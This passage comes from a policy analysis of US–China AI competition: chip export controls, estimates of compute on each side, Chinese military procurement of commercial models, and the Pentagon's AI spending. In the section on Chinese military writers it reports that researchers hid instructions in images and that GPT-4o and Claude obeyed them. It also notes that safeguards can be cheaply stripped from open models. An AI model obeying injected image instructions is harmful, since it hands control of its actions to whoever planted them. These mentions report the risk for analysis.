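Beijing then discouraged the purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. In September the regulator told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. By November, according to Reuters, the government had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. It also supported Chinese chipmakers through a $47 billion national investment fund set up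 in 2024 and cheaper electricity for data centres that used their products.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, this time in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The H200 does arithmetic almost seven times as fast as the H20. BIS added the policy to its rules in January 2026. That month Chinese officials reportedly told customs agents to block the chip, though Nvidia later shipped some.

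These American decisions seem to have followed the trade talks and the arguments inside the White House more closely than the state of Chinese AI. The best Chinese models got better quickly throughout 2025, and a government that was simply racing would have tightened its controls as they improved.

Beijing turned away some of the fast chips it could get, accepting slower progress now in return for a chip industry that Washington could not cut off later. A government that expected a few months' lead in AGI to decide everything would have taken them all, so Beijing's choice doesn't look like a sprint. That fits the view that China isn't racing to AGI, but it also fits a government preparing for a long contest.

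### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for Asia, the Commerce Department released the biggest tightening of chip export controls in his second term. The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It makes four main changes.

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
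- Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
- Chinese chip designers will find it harder to have advanced chips made by factories in other countries.
- BIS formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced.

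The first change closes a loophole for renting computing power. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting it out was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

The rule does not ban all renting. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and it exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. There is also a threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does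 about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, a little over a third of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. With that many chips, a company could repeat V3's training in about five months. Training V4-Pro would take well over a year, and a model of Kimi K3's size would probably take longer. The threshold has little effect on small customers or the training of older kinds of model, but it makes training a new frontier model abroad impractical without a licence.

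Data centres count as one only if they are linked. This matters less for running a model than for training it, because a company can run copies in many places. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now train their models at home and run them abroad.

BIS again gave a military reason, saying that the restricted computing power could support better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The exemption for recommendation systems suggests that BIS tried to match the rule to that reason. But the rule covers a Chinese company training a customer-service chatbot as well as one working for the armed forces, because nobody can tell from the chips what a model will be used for.

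A scandal helps explain the rule's timing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese spy. BIS officials acknowledged in their announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than the Commerce Department.

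Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after 11 days. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) quotes Trump as having "felt very strongly" that Huang should return. So within two weeks, the administration imposed its toughest chip rule and Trump supported the return of the best-known opponent of such rules.

The rule was a response to Chinese companies that had found a way around earlier American rules. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but did not name any.

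### China's draft list of AI technologies

A month earlier, on 16 October, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover a Chinese company deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners using the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would exempt anything already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse (AsiaOne, October 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

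The list shows that Beijing now considers some Chinese AI worth keeping from others, which it had less reason to do when Chinese models were far behind. The list might also give China something to trade in negotiations. But it exempts open-source releases, the main way Chinese AI reaches foreigners, so it would do little to keep published Chinese models from rivals.

The two countries' rules on models are also moving in opposite directions. A month after China proposed its list, BIS abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced American models. The timing suggests that the two governments are not copying each other's restrictions.

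### How much computing power each side has

Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated in November 2026 that China had roughly a seventh of the United States' computing capacity. The gap is much narrower in Everlyn and colleagues' count of data-centre electricity, which put China at about 43% of the American level.

Much of the computing power Chinese companies use is outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud", 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that they rent foreign capacity equivalent to one million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by ABC News, estimated in October that renting could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by then. Both forecasts were made before the November rule.

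Smuggling also adds to China's chip supply. AIAIAI.FYI reports, based on SemiAnalysis data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If we assume for illustration that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips.

Chinese output is harder to estimate. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The 910C does arithmetic about 80% as fast as an H100, so a full year's production would equal about 480,000 H100s, less than half of what Chinese companies rent abroad. Actual output may differ from the plan, and the figure excludes other makers such as Alibaba and Cambricon. Huawei's factories lack the best lithography machines, so more of their chips are faulty, and high-bandwidth memory has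 been scarce since the 2024 controls.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all computing power available to Chinese firms under two American policy scenarios. In one, Chinese companies can rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the other, the United States enforces the November rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

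| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands well | 2030, if it expands poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell and rent | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Rhodium finds that strict controls would double the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027, from 6 to 12. If the American total is the same in both cases, then without those controls Chinese firms would get about half of their 2027 computing power from American chips that they rent, smuggle or buy under licence. Even if the two countries are racing, China's AI industry still depends heavily on the United States.

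### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese companies give the best evidence that the controls hurt. Tencent told investors that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", and its president, Martin Lau, expected delays in training its next models. Customers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count cited by AIAIAI.FYI.

However, after four years of controls, the best Chinese models are still only months behind the American ones. Distillation and rented or smuggled chips may partly explain why the gap is so small. Nobody has yet seen what controls would do without these leaks, so the record is hard to interpret.

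Jensen Huang and others argue that the controls do lasting harm to American interests because they push China to make its own chips. Before 2022, Chinese technology companies mostly preferred Nvidia's products, so domestic chipmakers had few large customers whose orders could help them improve. The controls gave them those customers. In September 2026, Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. But China wanted to make its own chips before the controls, so some of this progress would have come anyway.

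Rhodium's figures make it possible to say how large the effect would have to be. Suppose that Chinese chipmaking would expand poorly if companies could easily get Nvidia's chips, and well if they couldn't. The American advantage in 2030 would then be five to one under either policy. In every other combination strict controls leave the United States further ahead. Huang's argument therefore needs more than evidence that controls help Chinese chipmakers. They have to make the difference between a weak industry and a strong one. (If they do, the United States would also have lost its leverage by 2030, which the ratios don't show.)

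By keeping Nvidia chips out of state-funded data centres, Beijing shows that it too thinks easy access to them would hold domestic chipmakers back. But this policy also undermines Huang's alternative of keeping China dependent by selling to it. Beijing has already taken steps to avoid that dependence, so American sales may bring in revenue and speed up Chinese AI without giving Washington much lasting influence.

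Anthropic, by contrast, argues that the United States and its allies mainly need to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power. According to Rhodium, those who share this view think AI may soon be able to improve itself, so the next few years matter more than Chinese chip output in the 2030s. They also think that slowing China down would let America slow down for safety. Anthropic and Nvidia each take a position that suits its business. The two sides disagree mainly about timing. The 12-to-1 ratio matters a great deal if a lead in 2027 is likely to be decisive, but the 2030 figures matter more if AI develops gradually.

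### Racing or bargaining?

The case for calling this an arms race rests on the reaction and relative aims tests. Washington has said it wants the largest possible lead, it gives military reasons for its controls, and Chinese measures have followed American ones within days. Each side's actions also gave the other a reason to act. American controls led Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, which led to the November rule.

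Selling a rival the most important input is harder to reconcile with an arms race, though there is a precedent. Before the First World War, British steelmakers made armour for the Royal Navy's battleships using a process they had licensed from its German developer, Krupp. That trade did not stop the Anglo-German naval race. The H200 sales differ because the US government approved them and took a share of the money. That makes little sense if it believed the chips were helping to arm an enemy in a close contest.

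In Richardson's equations, one country's arms always push the other to build more. China's limits on rare earths had the opposite effect in 2025, when they helped persuade Washington to sell chips again. Both sides were using control over supplies to get concessions, as countries in trade disputes often do. Most of the exchange since 2022 looks more like economic pressure than a military build-up, even though military fears started it.

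The competition could still become more like an arms race. Mutual dependence gives each government a reason to hold back, and both are trying to end that dependence. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. China is doing much the same for chips. Each is protecting itself against being cut off, but this creates a security dilemma, because a country that no longer needs its rival's supplies can cut off that rival with less harm to itself.

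## The Chinese military's purchases of commercial AI

The US government justifies its chip controls mainly by citing the danger that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), will use advanced AI. The PLA publishes notices for many of its AI purchases so that companies can bid. These notices are more useful for the arms test than national plans because they list specific military tasks. However, they provide little evidence of whether the purchased systems work.

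### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave it modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and "informatisation" connected them through data networks. The current stage, "intelligentisation", means using AI and other new technologies to analyse the data from those networks, so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely.

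*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects this to two ideas in Chinese doctrine. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts its forces depend on. "Multi-domain precision warfare" is the PLA's main concept for doing this, with AI helping to find the weak points. Suppose 40 missile launchers all get their targets from two radars. An army that knows this can strike the radars instead of the launchers, but to identify them it may have to compare satellite images, radio signals and drone video faster than people can.

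China's big state-owned arms companies have struggled to develop this kind of technology, so the PLA has turned to civilian suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods too. "Military-civil fusion", which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to defence policy, also brings civilian companies and universities into military work, partly by making it easier for them to bid for contracts.

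Beijing needs to attract bidders for military contracts, which suggests that not every Chinese technology company already works for the PLA. Some American officials nonetheless cite military-civil fusion as evidence that none of these companies is really civilian. A 2017 law does oblige Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so a company would find it hard to refuse if the security services asked for help.

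### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, though some may have undisclosed state ties.

The state-owned companies still got most of the money. On contracts for which the PLA published a price, they earned $242.9 million, 63% of the total for the 338 winners, while the companies without declared state owners earned $100.8 million. The state-owned companies' average contract was worth more than four times as much. The China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other company.

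The most successful of the other companies, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and one for a decision-support system. PIESAT, which works with satellite data, and the drone maker JOUAV also did well. None of the three developed any of the frontier models that CAISI has tested. Private companies clearly matter to the PLA, but these contracts don't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot sells to it.

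Private companies were already supplying the Chinese military with AI in 2020. *Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study, examined 343 AI equipment contracts from that year. Most of the 273 suppliers it identified were private technology companies founded after 2010.

The records also show roughly how fast these purchases are growing. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%. McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16%, apparently because they divided by the 2024 number. The value of the awards rose by 12.5%. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in 2024, so these purchases grew faster than military spending as a whole, but more slowly than one would expect in a crash programme.

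The sums are also small. The 2,090 contracts with published prices came to $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. But the records leave out secret contracts, which probably cover the most important weapons, and they end a month before DeepSeek released R1. The PLA's spending on AI could be much larger than the records show, and growing much faster.

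### What the PLA asks for

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published over the same two years. Most had small budgets, and the PLA often wanted delivery within three to six months. This suggests that it was trying many things to see which worked. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

Many of the requests were for use in combat. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar, help torpedoes find their targets, assess damage after an attack, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It also asked for a system that would make deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) from a library of material in at least ten languages.

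Other requests were for security products that any large organisation might use, including cameras that recognise faces at the gates of bases, tools for spotting unusual network traffic, and software that searches phones, perhaps soldiers' own, for signs of gambling. The PLA also wanted better forecasts of fog and tides, which make ordinary sailing safer, and data on water temperature and salinity, which is useful for hunting submarines.

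Nobody has worked out what share of the requests is routine. Probasco and colleagues did not count them by purpose because many are too vague. They also excluded medical systems and left most requests for education and training to later papers, so the PLA's full list probably contains more routine work than their account does.

### The notices in the House report

The joint House report of 20 November 2026 cites newer purchasing records that name specific Chinese models. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, describes five of them.

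| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network, which staff could adapt for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for development work on an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | Models for building software and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
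| 2 July 2026 | Help with writing and checking medical records and with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A model for a cyber training range | DeepSeek |

Any large employer or hospital might make the office and medical purchases. The January notice is harder to interpret because a command information system might help a general choose targets or might only relay orders and reports. The PLA was buying servers for development work, so at least part of the system was probably unfinished.

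The cyber range is the clearest military case of the five. It is an isolated set of computers on which people practise attacking and defending networks. The PLA wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" there. Defenders use such ranges too, and "penetration" is the usual word for testing one's own security. But the Chinese military also spies on and attacks foreign networks, and people who practise with an AI attacker learn how to use one.

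A purchase notice only shows what a buyer wanted. The PLA may have cancelled some of these projects, or found the models were not good enough. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They also chose which notices to cite, and their chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so five examples can't show how common such purchases are. The examples do show that parts of the PLA were interested in commercial models over 21 months, and for more than office work.

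The evidence about psychological warfare is slightly stronger. CNAS reports that PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek. A supplier had started work, though that doesn't mean the unit has used the system against anyone.

### The visits to Zhipu

The House committees also reported a more direct link between the PLA and a developer. They said people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes intercepting communications, cyber-espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

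In American intelligence reports, moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't corroborated enough for a firmer judgement. If the committees used the phrase in the same way, their inference about the channel is reasonable but could still be wrong.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 that August, and the model was much better at writing cyberattacks than its predecessor. An espionage unit would be interested in that, but it could have downloaded the model like everyone else. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from such a model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power. If the visits were about GLM-5.3, the bureau probably wanted something that Zhipu doesn't publish, such as early access or help from its engineers. The visitors might also have been checking the company's security or discussing something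 else.

Zhipu denies having military ties. The US Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation, three months after the PLA asked for GLM models for its office network. Repeated visits by a cyber-espionage bureau are much better evidence of a relationship than a procurement notice that names a model. But meetings with an intelligence service don't by themselves make a company part of the armed forces, since American AI companies also talk to US intelligence agencies.

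In June 2025 a senior US State Department official made a stronger accusation against DeepSeek, telling Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official also said that procurement records for the PLA and related organisations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Those mentions show how popular DeepSeek's models are with these buyers, but not that the company helped them, and the official did not publish evidence that it had.

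### Military research with American models

Chinese military researchers have also used American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed more than 60 of the papers and published the findings separately.

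In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They therefore trained a Chinese model that could run inside military networks, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code as training data. Reuters says the code was sensitive. However, sending secret code to OpenAI would have exposed the kind of information the researchers wanted to protect, so they may have used less sensitive examples for the training.

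Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a program that classifies text. They proposed using the program to monitor social media, which is closer to censorship or policing than to war.

Two other studies used distillation for weapons. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could carry it and keep analysing video for navigation and targeting after losing contact with its operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar to recognise targets in simulated naval operations. AsiaOne does not describe the original models as American, so these studies don't show that the PLA distilled targeting capabilities from Claude or GPT.

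Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, notes that publication takes a year or two, so the papers describe experiments on the models of 2023 and 2024. Cheung therefore treats their results as a minimum for what China can do now. Readers of the papers may also overestimate how much the PLA still needs American models. GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, and Chinese researchers can now download far better Chinese models. Cheung considers distillation important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

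Some details are uncertain. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96. Three of Cheung's endnotes also appear to be attached to the wrong papers. Reuters says it verified the academic literature, so these errors probably don't affect the main findings.

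### What has the PLA put into service?

Drones are the most visible result of China's military modernisation. According to The Decoder, the PLA showed drones and autonomous aircraft at its parade in Beijing in September 2025. Earlier that year, the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that Reuters described as able to carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. Spectators at a parade or product launch can't tell how much a machine does without a human operator, or how well it would work while an enemy was jamming its signals.

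Even less is public about software for targeting and command. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for locating, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing the damage afterwards. The researchers could not establish which projects succeeded or how far the PLA has adopted the results.

The Pentagon published its annual report on China's armed forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), in December 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the report stated that China had been catching up with the United States in generative AI, which produces text and images. That statement is about the quality of China's models, and an army can be slow to use even excellent models.

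### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese military writers have long been frank about the PLA's problems. In 2019 Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, pointed out that Chinese military newspapers repeatedly use the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its officers have been able to learn these skills in combat.

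Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason the PLA wants AI systems to support decisions. But an officer who can't judge a situation will also struggle to notice when the software is wrong. The researchers warn that relying too much on such systems could lead to miscalculation and escalation. The PLA has also asked for software that predicts political events from news and social media, so a mistake could affect how China interprets American intentions as well as where it aims its missiles.

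Chinese scholars also often write about how hard it is to keep the PLA's networks secure in peace and war, according to Probasco and colleagues. In its study of the 2020 contracts, CSET suggested that the PLA might make up for weaknesses in its networks by putting AI on the weapons themselves. The drone research at the National University of Defence Technology fits that prediction. Fear of losing communications therefore gives the PLA a reason to let machines do more without human control.

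Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found that Chinese experts were concerned about data, communications and testing. More recently, researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which has close ties to the PLA, hid written instructions inside pictures of tanks and warships. According to Cheung, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude obeyed them. An enemy could try the same trick on a command system that used AI to interpret images.

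The PLA may keep buying AI despite these doubts. Writers who want more money for data or testing have a reason to emphasise what is missing, and the PLA's stream of small, quick purchases suggests that it would rather experiment than wait until every problem is solved.

### Is the PLA reacting to the United States?

Many of the purchases are clearly a reaction to American power. Probasco and colleagues found that the Chinese military was particularly interested in detecting American naval forces on and under the sea and in countering American satellites. American submarines would be among the greatest dangers to a Chinese invasion fleet heading for Taiwan, and they are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones.

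But the United States had those submarines and satellites long before it had useful military AI. If the Pentagon stopped all its work on AI, the PLA would still want to find the submarines, and AI would still be a promising way to do it. Beijing's claim to Taiwan also gives it a reason to arm that doesn't depend on American AI, much like the g in Richardson's equations. The purchases therefore largely meet the reaction test for a general military rivalry, but they are much weaker evidence of a separate race in AI, in which restraint by one side would lead to restraint by the other.

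Some Chinese efforts imitate American ones more directly. The Decoder reports that some resemble two American programmes: Replicator, for fielding large numbers of cheap drones, and CJADC2, for connecting the sensors and commanders of different services. Similar programmes aren't always copies, because two armies with similar problems and technology may reach the same answer independently. The Chinese and American militaries have also both learned a great deal about drones from the war in Ukraine.

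The PLA's purchases of office and medical AI can be explained without reference to the United States. These systems may make the PLA more efficient, but so would other ordinary software, such as a better accounting program. If every AI purchase by an army counted as part of an arms race, almost any modern army would be a participant.

### Why open-weight models blur the line

Running an open-weight model takes surprisingly little equipment. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Eight of Nvidia's H20 chips, with 96 gigabytes of memory each, can hold 768 gigabytes, so V3 fits on a single server. A PLA unit could download the model on an ordinary computer, carry it to a closed network on a disk, and run it there without DeepSeek ever knowing. (Serving thousands of users or a large swarm of drones would take many more chips, and the PLA has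 asked for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD.)

American companies use Chinese models in much the same way. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States for customer support. It had not paid a Chinese developer or made a commercial agreement with one. A PLA hospital could likewise use Qwen without having any relationship with Alibaba. Whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 also used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, but that doesn't mean that DeepSeek helped them.

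The PLA has also used an American open-weight model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted Meta's Llama into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation. Few people would take this as evidence that Meta was building AI for the PLA, and a procurement notice that names DeepSeek is no better evidence that DeepSeek is doing so.

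Chinese developers could still be helping the PLA through contractors, since a public award notice might name only the contractor. Better evidence of military work would be a contract with the developer itself, engineers working at a military site, or a version of the model that the developer had trained on secret data. The visits to Zhipu seem to give investigators a reason to look for such evidence there, but nobody has published any yet.

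The uncertainty also makes the security dilemma worse. In the naval race, the British could tell a battleship from a merchant ship. An American official who sees a Chinese model improve at programming can't tell whether it will mainly help software companies or the Cyberspace Force, and it may well help both. A cautious official will then treat some of China's commercial progress as military progress, even if the developer's aims were only commercial. Chinese officials have the same problem with American models.

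Developers of closed models have more control over military use, because a customer needs continued access to the company's service or its help installing the model. Developers of open-weight models can write restrictions into a licence, as Meta did, but they have no practical way to enforce them on an army's isolated network.

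## The Pentagon's AI programme and its dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon publishes far more about its use of AI than the PLA does. Its budget requests and many of its orders are public, and a lawsuit in 2026 made some officials' private emails public as well. The Trump administration, which now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, uses the phrase "AI arms race" in its military documents. It also tried to blacklist Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI developers, after the company refused to allow two military uses of its models.

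### From Project Maven to language models

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military use quickly, beginning with software that finds objects in drone video. Work had argued a year earlier that the United States needed an advantage that China and Russia could not easily copy. After its employees protested, Google said in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract for the project. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

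Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff find targets. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours in that year's war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. He said it included a government version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. His account comes from a lawsuit over an xAI data centre, in which the government had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok. It is unclear from his account how much Grok contributed to choosing the targets. Even so, nobody has produced comparable evidence of the PLA using a commercial model in combat.

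Most military users of AI use it in an office. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models, first Google's Gemini and later ChatGPT and Grok. Hegseth suggested using it for research, formatting documents and analysing video. The Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025.

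Drones cost much more. The Biden administration announced the Replicator drone programme in 2023, citing China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) has since replaced Replicator. Hegseth also plans a new military command for autonomous warfare, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the budget.

### Hegseth's orders

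On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains for contractors. In the most important, the AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He added that moving too slowly was more dangerous for the department than "imperfect alignment".

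Hegseth did not define "alignment". He may have meant it in the AI researchers' sense. He may also have meant agreement among the offices that have to approve a new system, since the passage is about how quickly the department adopts AI. Either way, he was telling officials to take more risk in order to move faster.

The orders require suppliers to make it possible to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

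Hegseth also ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". Two of the seven, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are mainly for office work.

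Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. This is close to the rushed testing Scharre warned of in 2021. The department has also asked for money to evaluate its AI tools and test autonomous systems, though partly to deliver them sooner.

The strategy plainly meets the tests for arms and relative aims, since it directs the department to build on its lead and achieve "Military AI Dominance". It is less clear whether it meets the test for reaction. Hegseth mentioned adversaries several times but never named China, and he described the race as "fueled by" commercial innovation in America's private sector. An army hurrying to keep up with its suppliers' products would behave much like one hurrying to keep up with an enemy.

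### How fast the budget is growing

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began that October. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect the services' sensors and commanders. It also lists $54 billion for drones and other autonomous or remotely operated systems, and $20.6 billion for defences against them.

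Much of this money depends on Congress passing a separate budget reconciliation bill. The whole request includes $350 billion of such "mandatory" funding, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down by programme. Excluding this funding changes the figures substantially.

| | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 request without the extra bill |
|---|---|---|---|
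| All defence | $1,009 billion | $1,450 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Drones and defences against them | about $25 billion | $74.6 billion | $21 billion |
| AI and command networks | no comparable figure | $58.5 billion | at most $12.5 billion |

The 2026 figure for drones is an estimate based on a report by Executive Gov, a trade publication, that the request would triple spending on drones and counter-drone technology. Such spending would grow by about 200% in one year, compared with 44% for defence as a whole. Without the extra bill, spending on drones would not grow and would probably fall.

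The tripling is a better measure of growth than the proposed increase in DAWG's funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this funding would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all the department's work on unmanned systems under one office for the first time, so much of the increase comes from moving money between accounts.

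The closest figure to a baseline for AI spending is the $5 billion that Scharre cited for research and development in 2020. Growth from $5 billion to $58.5 billion in seven years would be about 42% a year, compared with about 11% for the whole defence budget. If Congress refuses the mandatory money, the rates drop to about 14% for AI and 7% for defence. Both AI rates probably overstate the growth, because the 2020 figure covered only research and development, while the new one includes command networks.

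The difference comes from a single item, $46 billion for a government-owned "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and secure data centres. According to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*, the portion in the procurement budget had no funding in 2025 or 2026. The department describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment, so it would not spend the full amount in 2027.

In 2020 AI spending was far too small to push growth in total military spending past Scharre's 10% threshold for an arms race. The 2027 request comes close, as the AI Arsenal and the increase for drones add up to about $96 billion, or 9.5% of the 2026 budget.

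But relatively little of the drone money is for AI. Of the $53.6 billion that depends on the extra bill, $16.9 billion is for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion is for defences against them and $13.5 billion is for supplying forces under attack. Only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", in which machines work together. Buying more drones with human pilots doesn't show that the United States is racing in AI.

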